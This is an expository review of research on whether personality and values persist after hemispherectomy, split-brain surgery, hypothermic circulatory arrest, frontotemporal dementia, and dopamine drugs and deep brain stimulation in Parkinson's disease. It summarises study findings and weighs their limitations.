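*The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) followed patients who had surgery at Johns Hopkins Hospital at an average age of 7.2. About five years later, 65% were free of seizures, and only six of the 71 families or patients had reservations about the operation. The average IQ was in the 70s for children with Rasmussen's encephalitis or a stroke and in the 30s for those with cortical dysplasia. Most of this impairment came before the surgery. Of the 53 children with IQ scores from before and after, 34 had scores that changed by less than 15 points, 11 had larger drops and eight had larger gains.

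Language can slowly recover even after the loss of the left hemisphere, which usually handles it. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) summarises a French study of six children who had left-sided surgery between the ages of four and eight. Their verbal comprehension took between three and eight years to reach the normal range, and they remained weak at judging grammar and repeating words. Patients may not become independent as adults. The Brain Recovery Project, a charity for patients' families, cites interviews in which parents of 115 children reported that 83% could walk independently, but only 24% of those who had reached adulthood had paid work.

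### Behaviour and personality afterwards

Pulsifer and colleagues also had parents fill in a checklist of behavioural and emotional problems, and 29 children had scores from both before and after surgery. The average fell by about 4 points on a scale with an SD of 10, meaning slightly fewer problems. An improvement of 0.4 SD is about what psychotherapy achieves, but with no comparison group, it could reflect the end of the seizures, growing up or the parents' relief. At follow-up, most of the children scored more than 1 SD below the norm for social activities and friendships. The researchers give no scores for these from before surgery, so the surgery may not be the cause.

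Other studies also tend to find that behaviour improves. *Clinical outcomes of hemispherectomy for epilepsy in childhood and adolescence* (Devlin, Cross and colleagues, 2003) reported on 33 children and found better behaviour in 92% of those who had behaviour problems before surgery. But the result may depend on the measure. *Psychopathology in children before and after epilepsy surgery* (2025), which covers epilepsy surgery in general, reports that most studies using questionnaires found improvement, while those using formal psychiatric diagnoses found no overall change, because some children lost a diagnosis and others gained one.

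*Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing character. It studied four adults, three without a working right hemisphere and one without a left. All four scored in the average range on a test of perceiving and reasoning about emotions. None rated themselves as having the social impairments typical of autism, and two reported unusually high empathy. The researchers found them indistinguishable from other people in conversation, including in laughing at jokes. Yet all four described some trouble in everyday social life, such as having few friends or misreading non-verbal signals.

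Hemispherectomy patients may rate themselves too favourably. In preliminary results from *Global Neurocognitive Outcomes and Daily Living Skills after Pediatric Hemispherectomy* (Paul, 2026), patients rated their own daily living skills as above average, while informants rated them as impaired. The gap was widest for practical matters such as self-care and work. Everyday self-control and planning were in the typical range overall. Patients who had lost the right hemisphere had a higher average IQ than those who had lost the left (81 against 63), though the sample excluded people who couldn't speak.

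These studies measure problems, skills and social understanding. None includes scores for Big Five traits or values from both before and after surgery, so the claim that patients keep their personality depends mostly on the absence of complaints.

### Networks in a single hemisphere

Brain imaging gives some idea of how one hemisphere functions without the other. When a person rests in a scanner, activity in some brain regions rises and falls together. Researchers call a set of such regions a network, and most networks span both hemispheres. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, scanned six people aged 20 to 31 who had lost a hemisphere between the ages of three months and 11 years. They divided each remaining hemisphere into 200 patches belonging to seven standard networks, and compared the results with single hemispheres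 from 1,482 healthy people.

Patches in the same network were about as strongly linked as in healthy people, but links between patches in different networks were stronger than usual. The strength of these between-network links was above the 95th percentile of the healthy group in four of the six patients and above the 90th in one other. Each patient's pattern of links was also stable and distinctive. For five of the six, the researchers could pick out the person's second scan from over 1,000 others by its similarity to the first.

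The extra links between networks might be how one hemisphere compensates. However, the patients with more typical links seemed to have better cognitive abilities, which would suggest that the extra links are a sign of strain. Six people are too few to settle this. Kliemann and colleagues also chose people who were doing well, so their study shows what a single hemisphere can support in a good case, but we can infer little from it about the typical patient.

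### Cutting the corpus callosum

In a callosotomy, the surgeon removes almost no tissue but cuts the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the hemispheres, to stop seizures spreading from one side to the other. Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues began testing these "split-brain" patients in the 1960s. They relied on the fact that each hemisphere receives sight and touch mainly from the opposite side. When they flashed a word to the left of where the patient was looking, it reached the right hemisphere but not the left, which usually controls speech.

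*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a patient called Joe saw the word "Texas" on his left. He drew a cowboy hat with his left hand but could not explain why. Sperry and Gazzaniga took such results to mean that each hemisphere had become a separate conscious mind, and that only one of the two could talk.

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this view in 2017. Their patients could report whether and where something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, equally well in words or with either hand. But they could not compare pictures on opposite sides of the visual field. Pinto concluded that perception was divided but that each patient was still one conscious person. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), a later experiment with one patient, found that he had stopped combining the two halves of a scene automatically without noticing,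 though he could still combine them deliberately.

Critics reply that the hemispheres may cue each other, for example through small movements of the eyes or face. Intact pathways below the cortex may also carry simple information, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. Any of these could make two minds look like one. De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides, agree that the evidence can't yet settle whether there is one mind or two.

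Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of the splenium, its rearmost part. TJ, a patient with a complete cut, could point to where the researchers had touched her hand in all 26 trials when she answered with the same hand, but in only 4 of 30 when she had to show the matching spot on the other hand. BT got every trial right in both conditions. He also showed no disconnection in vision or language, although the splenium is thought to carry mainly visual information. Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found in brain scans that such a remnant can keep the two hemispheres' activity fully coordinated.

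The results for TJ count against Pinto's claim that patients respond equally well with either hand, but a failure to pass information between the hemispheres doesn't prove that there are two minds. BT's results matter more for robustness, because he lost most of the connection with no measurable effect on these tasks, while TJ lost slightly more and had severe effects. If severe effects appear only past a threshold, knowing that a moderate loss is harmless doesn't help much in predicting the effects of a slightly larger one. But the threshold is uncertain, because some earlier patients with only the splenium left did show disconnections. Researchers tested those patients within about a year of surgery, while BT had about six years to adapt.

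### The character of split-brain patients

None of these experiments measured character. Joseph Bogen, one of the surgeons who performed the early operations, remarked on how socially ordinary his patients were. De Haan and colleagues report that, apart from some odd incidents soon after surgery, patients behave normally and say they feel unchanged. They add that nobody has systematically observed how these patients behave outside the laboratory. The patients' own testimony is also a problem because, if Sperry was right, "I feel the same" comes from the left hemisphere alone.

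Two smaller lines of research tested something closer to character, and both found differences. In 1986, Warren TenHouten and colleagues showed a short film about death and loss to eight patients and eight healthy people. The patients used fewer words for feelings when they described the film. Michael Miller and colleagues reported in 2010 that six patients with full or partial callosotomies judged actions mostly by their outcomes, while healthy people gave more weight to intentions. One patient thought it was acceptable for a waitress to serve sesame seeds to a customer she wrongly believed was allergic to them, because the customer wasn't harmed.

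Miller's team suggested that people who reason like this may not stand out in daily life because they compensate by thinking more slowly. The patients may also have had intact values but trouble keeping track of what someone in a story believed. Neither study tested its patients before surgery, so decades of epilepsy could have produced the same results.

### Waking after electrical silence

Surgeons can also stop most of the brain's activity without removing any of it. To repair the aorta near the heart, they sometimes have to stop the patient's circulation, using a technique called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. They first cool the patient to 20°C or below, which reduces the brain's need for oxygen so that it can survive 20 to 30 minutes without blood flow. As the brain cools, its electrical activity fades, and in many patients the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of that activity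 from the scalp, goes flat. After rewarming, most patients wake with their memories and recognise their families.

Cooling doesn't always flatten the EEG. In 109 patients whom Mark Stecker and colleagues studied in 2001, the EEG went flat at 17.8°C on average, with wide variation. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* reports that at least three-quarters of patients still have some activity at 20°C, and that they must be cooled to about 12.7°C before more than 95% have none. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (2025) covers 36 patients at ten hospitals, but only nine had usable EEG recordings, and three of these showed slow waves during the arrest. Even a flat recording can miss activity deep in the brain. So the argument from electrical silence applies only to patients whose EEG went flat, and it shows only that they lost most of their brain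 activity.

Follow-up studies have mostly measured cognition and quality of life. *Optimization of Hypothermic Protocols for Neurocognitive Preservation in Aortic Arch Surgery* describes a trial in which patients' overall cognition four weeks after surgery was about the same whether surgeons had used deep or moderate cooling. The trial compared temperatures, so it can't show the effect of the arrest itself. *Effect of moderate hypothermic circulatory arrest on neurological outcomes in elderly patients* cites a 2018 study by Stewart and colleagues, which found that quality of life was similar in patients who had undergone arrest and coronary surgery patients who had not. Longer arrests cause harm. *Neurocognitive Monitoring and Care During Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Bypass* reports that in infants with one particular heart defect, later IQ falls significantly once the arrest exceeds 42 minutes.

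No one seems to have measured these patients' personality or values. Families would surely notice if a relative's personality changed completely, but they could easily miss a shift of half a standard deviation, or attribute it to the shock of major surgery.

Still, recovery after the brain has fallen silent shows that memories and character don't exist only as a continuing pattern of firing. Something that lasts through the silence must store them in enough detail for normal activity to start again. The obvious candidates are the wiring between neurons and the strength of their synapses. But cooling also preserves the receptors on each neuron, the ion channels that control when it fires, the proteins inside it, and its stores of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole networks respond. Because the patient keeps all of these, recovery can't show which are necessary,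 or whether a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses, would be enough to reconstruct the person.

### Why half a brain can be enough

Personality can survive hemispherectomy probably partly because most brain structures come in pairs. The patient keeps one hippocampus, one amygdala and one vmPFC, still wired to each other. The seven Iowa patients had far smaller lesions, but their vmPFC was damaged on both sides, and their personalities changed. This suggests that the volume of lost tissue matters less than whether one working copy of each structure remains.

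The remaining hemisphere also keeps its supply of dopamine, serotonin and other neuromodulators, because surgeons leave the brainstem in place. *Case Report: Behavioral Disorder Following Hemispherotomy* describes a boy whose behaviour problems got worse after surgeons disconnected his damaged right hemisphere, then subsided when his doctors stopped valproate, an epilepsy drug. The disconnection may have changed how he reacted to the drug, so the case doesn't fully separate the two causes, but it does show that a child's behaviour can depend on medication after a hemisphere is disconnected.

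Only patients who lose a hemisphere later in life can show whether an established personality survives the loss. One of the people Kliemann and colleagues studied had surgery at three months, before he had an adult personality to lose. His case shows that a person can develop with one hemisphere, as do the cases in *Hemihydranencephaly* of people who were born missing a hemisphere and mostly learned well. Two of the adults in the 2021 study had their final operations at 15 and 20. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report: Resting-State Brain-Networks After Near-Complete Hemispherectomy in Adulthood*, describe a middle-aged man who was functioning well six years after a massive stroke and the surgery that followed. All seven of his networks had stronger links to other networks, as Kliemann found after childhood surgery, so the adult brain can apparently reorganise in a similar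 way. His case is the most relevant to robustness, but he is only one patient, and the researchers picked him because he had done well.

Most other patients had been ill for years before the operation. In Pulsifer's study, the children with Rasmussen's encephalitis had been having seizures for about three years, and those with disease on the left already had worse language than those with disease on the right. According to Cleveland Clinic's *Seizure freedom is the best single predictor of functional outcome*, almost all candidates are already weak on one side of the body and have no useful movement in that hand. By then, the healthy hemisphere has probably taken over some functions, and the diseased one may be disrupting the rest. If so, surgeons are removing much less working brain than the volume suggests, and the illness is a better test of how robust the child's personality is than the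 operation.

To separate the effects of the illness from those of the surgery, researchers would need personality ratings from before both, but hardly anyone has them. Even the cognitive records are incomplete. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* (2023), a surgical series, could not quantify changes in development because too many assessments were missing. Good records would still be hard to interpret, because rank-order stability is so low in childhood that parents' ratings of a healthy child at five and at twelve would often differ substantially. Researchers would need a large comparison group to tell whether children who had lost a hemisphere changed more than healthy children do.

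## Frontotemporal dementia and the loss of moral character

Most hemispherectomy patients have the surgery before they develop an adult character. Frontotemporal dementia (FTD), by contrast, usually starts in a person's fifties or sixties, when relatives have known them for decades. It slowly destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes, often on both sides. In behavioural-variant FTD, the form that affects character first, people can become cold or dishonest while they still remember their past and recognise everyone around them.

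### What the disease damages

The earliest damage is usually in the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the vmPFC. The first two contain von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells that are rare elsewhere in the brain. In a 2006 postmortem study, William Seeley and colleagues found that people with FTD had lost about three-quarters of these cells in the anterior cingulate, while people with Alzheimer's disease had lost few. Researchers are still unsure what the cells do, so their loss doesn't yet explain the symptoms.

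*Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk*, a 2024 case report, lists the main signs of the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia: disinhibition, apathy, loss of empathy, compulsive or ritualistic behaviour, and changes in eating. Doctors also look for poor planning alongside fairly good memory. Many patients don't notice that anything is wrong. In *Caregiver Experience with Frontotemporal Degeneration (FTD)*, a 2023 survey of 1,246 carers by Kane, Dodge and colleagues, only 36% said the patient was mostly or fully aware of the symptoms.

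Alzheimer's disease typically begins in and around the hippocampus, so memory fails first. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, kills the nerve cells that control the muscles and often leaves the mind intact. Comparing frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's and ALS offers a rough comparison between the loss of character, memory and movement.

### When relatives see a different person

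Strohminger and Nichols (2015) used this comparison to ask which losses make someone seem like a different person. They used online support groups to recruit 248 people close to a patient with FTD (76), Alzheimer's (114) or ALS (58). About three-quarters were the patient's spouse or partner, and most saw the patient daily. On average, they had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier.

The relatives rated how much the patient had changed on 64 traits since the illness began. The researchers selected the 15 of these that other people had judged most relevant to morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and the 15 judged least relevant, such as creativity, humour and sociability. The relatives also rated symptoms such as memory loss and depression, and answered four questions about whether the patient still seemed the same person. They answered a fifth question about daily functioning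 so that the researchers could check whether one disease was more disabling than the others.

| Average rating | ALS | Alzheimer's | FTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Relative still knows who the patient is (1–5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Depth of the changes (0–100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Seems like a stranger (1–4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Daily functioning impaired (1–5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

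On the four identity questions combined, patients with FTD seemed more changed than those with ALS by 1.54 standard deviations, and than those with Alzheimer's by 0.45. Daily functioning was about equally impaired in all three groups.

Strohminger and Nichols fitted a structural equation model to estimate how closely each symptom was associated with identity change when the others were held constant. A difference of 1 SD in moral change was associated with a difference of 0.73 SD in identity change. The figure was 0.15 for language problems and close to zero for memory loss, depression and the 15 non-moral traits. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in identity change.

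Moral change also had the highest figure within each type of dementia. In the FTD group it was 0.80, based on four symptoms instead of the trait ratings: antisocial behaviour, apathy, reduced empathy and lost inhibitions. Apathy is a questionable choice, because someone who becomes apathetic hasn't necessarily become a worse person. In the Alzheimer's group, the figure for moral traits was a little over 0.5.

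The evidence is weaker for dismissing memory loss than for the importance of moral change. The main model measured moral change with 15 ratings and memory loss with only one, and a single noisy rating tends to make a link look smaller than it is. When the researchers used five memory ratings in the Alzheimer's group, the figure for memory rose to 0.28. This was not statistically significant, but a sample of 114 patients doesn't rule out a modest effect. An independent study of spouses, *Are spousal carers' perceptions of continuity and discontinuity within the relationship influenced by the symptoms of dementia?*, does support the original finding. In that study, neither memory problems nor depression was associated with a sense that the relationship had been broken off.

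A more serious problem is that each patient's ratings all came from one relative on a single occasion. Greater moral change also went with a worse relationship between patient and relative. Strohminger and Nichols argue that the relationship suffers because the patient seems like a stranger. They tested the reverse order and it fitted the data less well, but a survey taken at one time can't establish which came first. A wife who feels abandoned may, for that reason alone, rate her husband as less loyal, less grateful and more like a stranger.

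"Not the same person" is also ambiguous, because a relative may just mean that the patient is very different from before. *The moral self and moral duties*, a study of imaginary brain transplants, acknowledges that its design can't fully separate judgements of identity from judgements of similarity. Either way, the ratings measure how the patient seems to someone else. They show that relatives care most about moral change, but they don't show whether the patient's values have changed.

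### New beliefs and tastes

There is little direct evidence on how FTD affects people's beliefs. Miller (2001), in *Neuroanatomy of the self*, reviewed 72 patients with FTD and found a dramatic change of self in seven. In six, the damage was mainly in the frontal lobe of the non-dominant hemisphere, which is usually the right. A change of self could mean new political or religious beliefs, but it could also mean a new style of dress, as ABC News reported in *Brain Area Affects Sense of 'Self'*. The one-in-ten figure therefore doesn't measure how often patients' values change, and the study would have missed subtler changes.

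Some patients acquire new commitments. *Neuroanatomical and cellular degeneration associated with a social disorder* describes one who built a set of values around positivity and the features of pigs, and another who became compulsively devoted to positivity and spirituality. Both had lost many neurons in the anterior temporal lobes. The woman in *Acquired Extroversion Associated With Bitemporal Variant of Frontotemporal Dementia* became the life of the party and expressed more concern for other people's happiness than before. She might have scored as more agreeable on a questionnaire, yet when doctors asked about the recent death of a favourite uncle, she said she was sad and soon began to giggle.

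### How many patients break the law

Researchers have counted offences more systematically than beliefs. *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) pooled 14 studies and found that on average 53% of patients with behavioural-variant FTD had shown "criminal risk behaviour", compared with 12% of those with Alzheimer's. Only 339 of the 236,360 people in the analysis were identified as having the behavioural variant. The definition of criminal risk behaviour was also very broad, including homicide, traffic violations and urinating in public, and most of the offences were minor.

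The individual studies are small, but they find more criminal behaviour in frontotemporal dementia (FTD) than in Alzheimer's disease. *Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia and Social and Criminal Transgressions* cites a study in which 16 of 28 patients with the behavioural variant had offended, compared with 2 of 28 with Alzheimer's. In a Swedish cohort of 220 patients with diagnoses confirmed at autopsy, 42% of those with FTD and 15% of those with Alzheimer's had behaved criminally, according to *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates*. Among those who offended, 82% of the FTD patients did so repeatedly, compared with 53% of the Alzheimer's patients.

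Police records give much lower figures. Ginters, Talaslahti and colleagues (2025), in *Criminal Trajectories Across the Dementia Timeline*, linked Finland's medical and police registers. Of 1,059 people with FTD, 15% had at least one recorded crime in the four years before diagnosis or the four years after, compared with 6% of 80,540 people with Alzheimer's. Much of the gap between 15% and 53% is probably due to what counts as an offence, since families remember thefts and gropings that nobody reported. Crime figures also leave out people who become callous without breaking any law.

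Age may also explain part of the difference between the diseases. The Finnish patients with FTD were roughly a decade younger than those with Alzheimer's, and younger people commit more crimes. But Schroeter and colleagues report that most FTD patients who offended had never done so before, which is hard to explain by age.

Of the 160 Finnish patients with FTD and a police record, 116 offended only before diagnosis, 22 only after it and 22 in both periods. Ginters and colleagues suggest that fewer patients offended after diagnosis because they were by then more severely ill, in care, or without a driving licence. The fall doesn't mean that their concern for others came back.

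### Does character change before the brain shrinks?

Families often say in hindsight that the person had been changing for years before the diagnosis. Some FTD is inherited, so researchers can follow mutation carriers before they fall ill. In *Longitudinal behavioral and neuropsychiatric changes and their MRI correlates* (2025), Lee, Chatterjee and colleagues followed 82 members of affected families for an average of 7.8 years, using only observations from before the onset of dementia. Ten carried a mutation in the *GRN* gene, 23 carried one in *C9orf72*, and 49 carried neither. At annual visits, informants used the Iowa Scales to compare the person with how they had been five years earlier.

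Impatience, insensitivity and other social problems grew faster in the *GRN* carriers than in relatives without a mutation. In the *C9orf72* carriers, trouble with planning and persistence grew faster instead. Yet among the 42 people with two brain scans, carriers lost grey matter no faster than non-carriers, and changes on the Iowa Scales were unrelated to grey-matter loss.

This may mean that personality began to change before the cortex measurably shrank. The two scans were only about 2.4 years apart, at the start of the study, and the researchers measured whole lobes, which could hide shrinkage in a small region. About 80% of the *GRN* carriers came from one large family. Both groups of carriers also developed more symptoms of depression than their relatives, which alone could make people irritable.

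Benussi, Bracca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal order of clinical, imaging, and biomarker changes*, found the opposite order in 489 patients with FTD and related diseases, most of them without a known mutation. They estimated when each measure reached half of its total change. A timed test of switching between numbers and letters reached that point first, followed by shrinkage of the insula and frontal lobes, and a questionnaire about behaviour reached it near the end. However, most patients already had symptoms when they joined, so the model had to extrapolate back to the years before onset. The questionnaire also covers 24 behaviours, so if problems accumulate one at a time, it will reach its halfway point late even if the first lapse of empathy came early.

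So the order is unsettled, and it may differ between forms of the disease. In *GRN* carriers, the first visible damage may be to white matter. Lee and colleagues found that white-matter abnormalities grew by about 15% a year in these carriers and 3% in non-carriers. *White matter hyperintensities precede other biomarkers in GRN frontotemporal dementia* (2025) reports that this damage comes before grey-matter loss. That would fit the evidence from lobotomy, in which cutting white-matter fibres was enough to change a person's character.

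### Lost values or lost control

A man with FTD who takes money from his daughter's purse may no longer care about harming her. Or he may still care but be unable to stop himself, or not realise that she will mind. He has lost a value only if he has stopped caring.

There is some evidence for a loss of control. According to the 2024 case report, patients may understand what they did and sometimes admit that it was wrong. The report attributes their behaviour to failing inhibitory circuits in the orbitofrontal, insular and cingulate cortex. In 2005 Mario Mendez and colleagues compared 26 FTD patients with 26 Alzheimer's patients and 26 healthy people. The FTD patients still knew the moral rules, much like EVR, who could say what a decent person would do, but their quick, emotional judgements about dilemmas were abnormal. However, someone can know a rule without caring about it, so these findings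 are equally compatible with a loss of values.

Zahn, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, argue that patients often lose social knowledge itself. They asked 19 patients which of two words was closer in meaning to a social term such as "adventurous", and which of an action's possible consequences was more likely, either immediately or in the long run. One long-term consequence was a falling standard of living for someone who ignores their employer's requests. Six patients were disproportionately worse at judging meanings than long-term consequences, and one showed the reverse. Five were worse at judging long-term consequences than immediate ones, and one showed the reverse.

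The type of loss depended partly on where the damage was. Patients with more shrinkage at the frontal pole than in the right anterior temporal lobe did worse on long-term consequences than on meanings, while patients with the opposite pattern of shrinkage did worse on meanings. Two patients who behave equally badly may therefore have lost different kinds of knowledge, in which case the dispute has no single answer. Still, finding a gap in a patient's knowledge doesn't prove that it caused the bad behaviour.

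In *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients and seven healthy people about moral dilemmas and the values they tried to live by. Patients mentioned kindness more often than the healthy group did, and five of the seven said they wouldn't break rules, compared with one of the seven healthy people. But patients described joy ten times and guilt once, while the healthy group described joy twice and guilt five times.

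Antoniou and colleagues conclude that patients' choices rest on positive emotion and prosocial values. This seems too generous. It is easy to praise kindness in an interview, and the patients failed to explain their answers 30 times, compared with three in the healthy group. Some of what they said may have been stock phrases they still used after losing the concern behind them. The seven patients may also be unusual, because they chose to sacrifice people about as often as the healthy group did, whereas the review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* found that patients consistently do so more often.

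### Telling the two apart

Researchers could get better evidence by testing patients in situations that demand little self-control. They could give a patient plenty of time, keep cash out of sight, and ask how much of a real payment should go to someone in need. A patient who still cares but can't resist temptation should give about as much as he would have before the illness. Apathy could also reduce his giving, so the researchers would need to compare how hard he works for himself and for others. If he will press a button a hundred times to win chocolate but not to help his wife, a general lack of drive can't explain the difference.

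Another test is whether the patient accepts restraints in advance. A man who hates stealing but can't stop has a reason to let his wife come with him to the shops, unlike a man who no longer minds stealing. Poor insight complicates the test, because a patient who doesn't believe he steals will also see no need for a chaperone. Researchers would first have to show him evidence of the thefts and check that he accepted it.

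Treatment could also help show whether a patient has lost his values or only his self-control. If a drug that reduced impulsiveness also restored his old generosity within days, he had probably kept his values throughout, since he would hardly have had time to relearn them. If he became calm and orderly but remained indifferent to his family, a loss of control would not explain his indifference.

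All of these tests need a baseline, and families' memories are a poor substitute. The gene carriers in Lee and colleagues' study already came in for annual assessments while they were well. If such visits included a values survey and a few choices with real money, researchers could see whether people stop endorsing their values before they stop acting on them, or long afterwards.

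## Dopamine drugs and deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease

Doctors can adjust a Parkinson's patient's treatment and see whether the old character comes back, whereas they can't reverse frontotemporal dementia to find out. They can raise, lower or stop a drug that acts mainly on one neuromodulator, dopamine, or turn an electrode in a known location up, down or off, in an adult whose personality formed decades earlier. This is the closest anyone can come to changing one thing at a time in a human brain, although the disease keeps changing the brain too.

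### How replacing dopamine can overdose healthy circuits

Dopamine neurons mostly fire at a slow, steady rate, with a burst when something is better than expected and a pause when it is worse. Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed in 1997 that this activity carries a prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. In the simplest models, the brain adds a small fraction of each error to its old expectation, so expectations move gradually towards the rewards received. Dopamine also affects how readily people start to move and how hard they will work for a reward.

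Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons unevenly. The cells that supply dopamine to the putamen, which helps to start movements, die earliest and in the greatest numbers, so patients become slow and stiff. The cells that supply the ventral striatum, a neighbouring region more involved in reward, largely survive for years. Dopamine medication reaches both regions, and a dose that restores the putamen may give the ventral striatum too much. Consistent with this, Roshan Cools and colleagues found in 2001 that medication made patients better at switching between tasks, which depends on the depleted circuits, but worse at noticing that a choice was no longer rewarded.

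The two main kinds of drug are levodopa, which neurons convert into dopamine, and dopamine agonists such as pramipexole and ropinirole, which act on the receptors directly. Agonists therefore keep stimulating the receptors during the pauses in dopamine neurons' firing that normally signal disappointment. They also bind strongly to D3 receptors, which are most common in the ventral striatum. Michael Frank and colleagues reported in 2004 that patients on dopamine medication learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones, and that patients off it did the reverse.

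A slot machine example shows how much this could matter. Suppose each play costs £1 and pays out £8 one time in ten. The player gains £7 on a win and loses £1 otherwise, for an average loss of 20p. Let k be the weight the player gives to disappointments relative to pleasant surprises. The player's expected gain per play, V, settles where the upward and downward corrections balance: 0.1 × (7 − V) = 0.9 × k × (V + 1). With k = 1, V is −20p, which is correct. With k = 0.5, V is about +45p. The second player cares about money as much as the first, but has learned to expect a profit from a losing machine.

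Gambling among patients on these drugs is surely more complicated than this example, and they often keep going even when they know they are losing. But the example shows how altering one parameter could ruin a careful person without changing what they value.

### How often it happens

The largest early survey, DOMINION, led by Daniel Weintraub and published in 2010, covered 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. It looked for four impulse control disorders: compulsive gambling, buying and sexual behaviour, and binge eating. Of the patients on a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had at least one, compared with 6.9% of the others. Because DOMINION examined each patient only once, it missed people whose disorder had come and gone or hadn't started yet.

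Corvol (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, reported on 411 French patients interviewed annually for up to five years. Among the 306 with no impulse control disorder at the start, the estimated five-year incidence was 51.5% in those who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12.4% in those who never had. MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought* reports 94 new cases, only four of them in patients who had never taken an agonist. That is 31% of the 306, but the estimated five-year incidence for the whole group is 46.1% because many patients were followed for less than five years and the estimate allows for cases that would have appeared later.

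Larger doses and longer treatment were each associated with a higher risk, while levodopa showed no strong association. However, doctors choose the doses rather than assigning them at random, and a patient who enjoys the effect may ask for more.

Many people without Parkinson's disease also shop or eat compulsively, so these rates need a baseline. In *Evolution of impulsive–compulsive behaviors and cognition in Parkinson’s disease*, 46.8% of 124 patients reported such behaviour at some point over four years, compared with 17.9% of 156 people without the disease. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Papay and Siderowf, 2013) compared newly diagnosed, untreated patients with healthy people. About a fifth of each group reported symptoms, so the disease alone doesn't seem to raise the risk. People who take agonists for restless legs can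 also develop these compulsions.

Rates also depend on who is asked. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease* (2026) notes that few patients raise the problem themselves and most tend to under-report it, which may be why doctors took years to notice the connection.

### Who is affected

At any one time, most people on agonists have no impulse control disorder, and nearly half of those in Corvol's study would go five years without one. They take much the same drugs as people who develop a disorder, and what people were like beforehand seems to explain part of the difference. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that those affected had developed Parkinson's younger and more often had an impulsive personality or an earlier impulse control disorder. *Risk factors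 for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson’s disease* adds depression, alcohol use, nicotine dependence and a family history of such disorders.

Some of this may be hindsight, since a man who has gambled away his savings can easily remember being reckless at 30. Genetic data don't depend on memory, and in 2016 Julia Kraemmer and colleagues used them to help predict which of 276 new patients would develop impulsive behaviour. Predictions based on age, treatment and similar facts scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding 13 gene variants raised the score to 0.76, which is useful but still far from reliable for an individual patient.

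If earlier impulsiveness does raise the risk, the drug is partly exaggerating tendencies people already had. The effect of a milligram of pramipexole would then depend on the person's existing personality, so a single figure for how robust personality is to that dose would mean little.

### Stopping the drug

In Corvol's study, the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists. *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, likewise found that most of these behaviours were more common among current users than former users.

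*Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, by Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues, mostly shows what happens when people keep taking the agonist, so it contradicts this less than it first seems to. The study followed 78 patients who had impulsive or compulsive disorders for an average of 4.4 years. At the end, 53.8% still had one, and Wirth and colleagues suggest thinking of the condition as chronic. But doctors had decided to withdraw the agonist in only 19.2% of these patients, and to cut the dose by more than half in 12.8%. Stopping is hard because movement gets worse and some patients become anxious or depressed and crave the drug.

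When a compulsion to gamble takes months to fade, the drug has probably caused lasting changes, such as learned expectations about slot machines or a habit of reaching for the phone. If agonists acted only on how the brain responds from moment to moment, the urge should fade within days, as the drug clears. Even with a normal response to losing, the player in the calculation above would have to lose many more times before the expectation fell back to −20p.

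### Electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus

When pills no longer control the symptoms, or cause too many side effects, surgeons may offer deep brain stimulation (DBS). They place a thin electrode in each side of the brain, usually in the subthalamic nucleus, and connect the electrodes to a pacemaker-like device in the chest that delivers over a hundred pulses a second. The nucleus is about the size of a lentil and normally helps hold back movement. Stimulation disrupts the abnormal rhythms that Parkinson's causes there, which eases stiffness and tremor and lets most patients lower their drug doses.

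The nucleus holds back choices as well as movements. In 2007 Frank and colleagues had patients choose between pairs of options they had learned were almost equally good. Most people slow down over such a choice, and so did patients with the stimulator off, but patients with it on did not. Dopamine medication had no effect on this slowing, though it weakened learning from bad outcomes. So a patient on an agonist and a patient with DBS can both look impulsive for different reasons.

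Circuits for movement, thought and emotion run close together in the area being stimulated, and current intended for one can spread to another. In a case from 1999, doctors in Paris turned on one contact of a 65-year-old woman's electrode, and within seconds she began to cry and said she no longer wanted to live. She had no history of depression. Her despair went away less than 90 seconds after they switched the current off.

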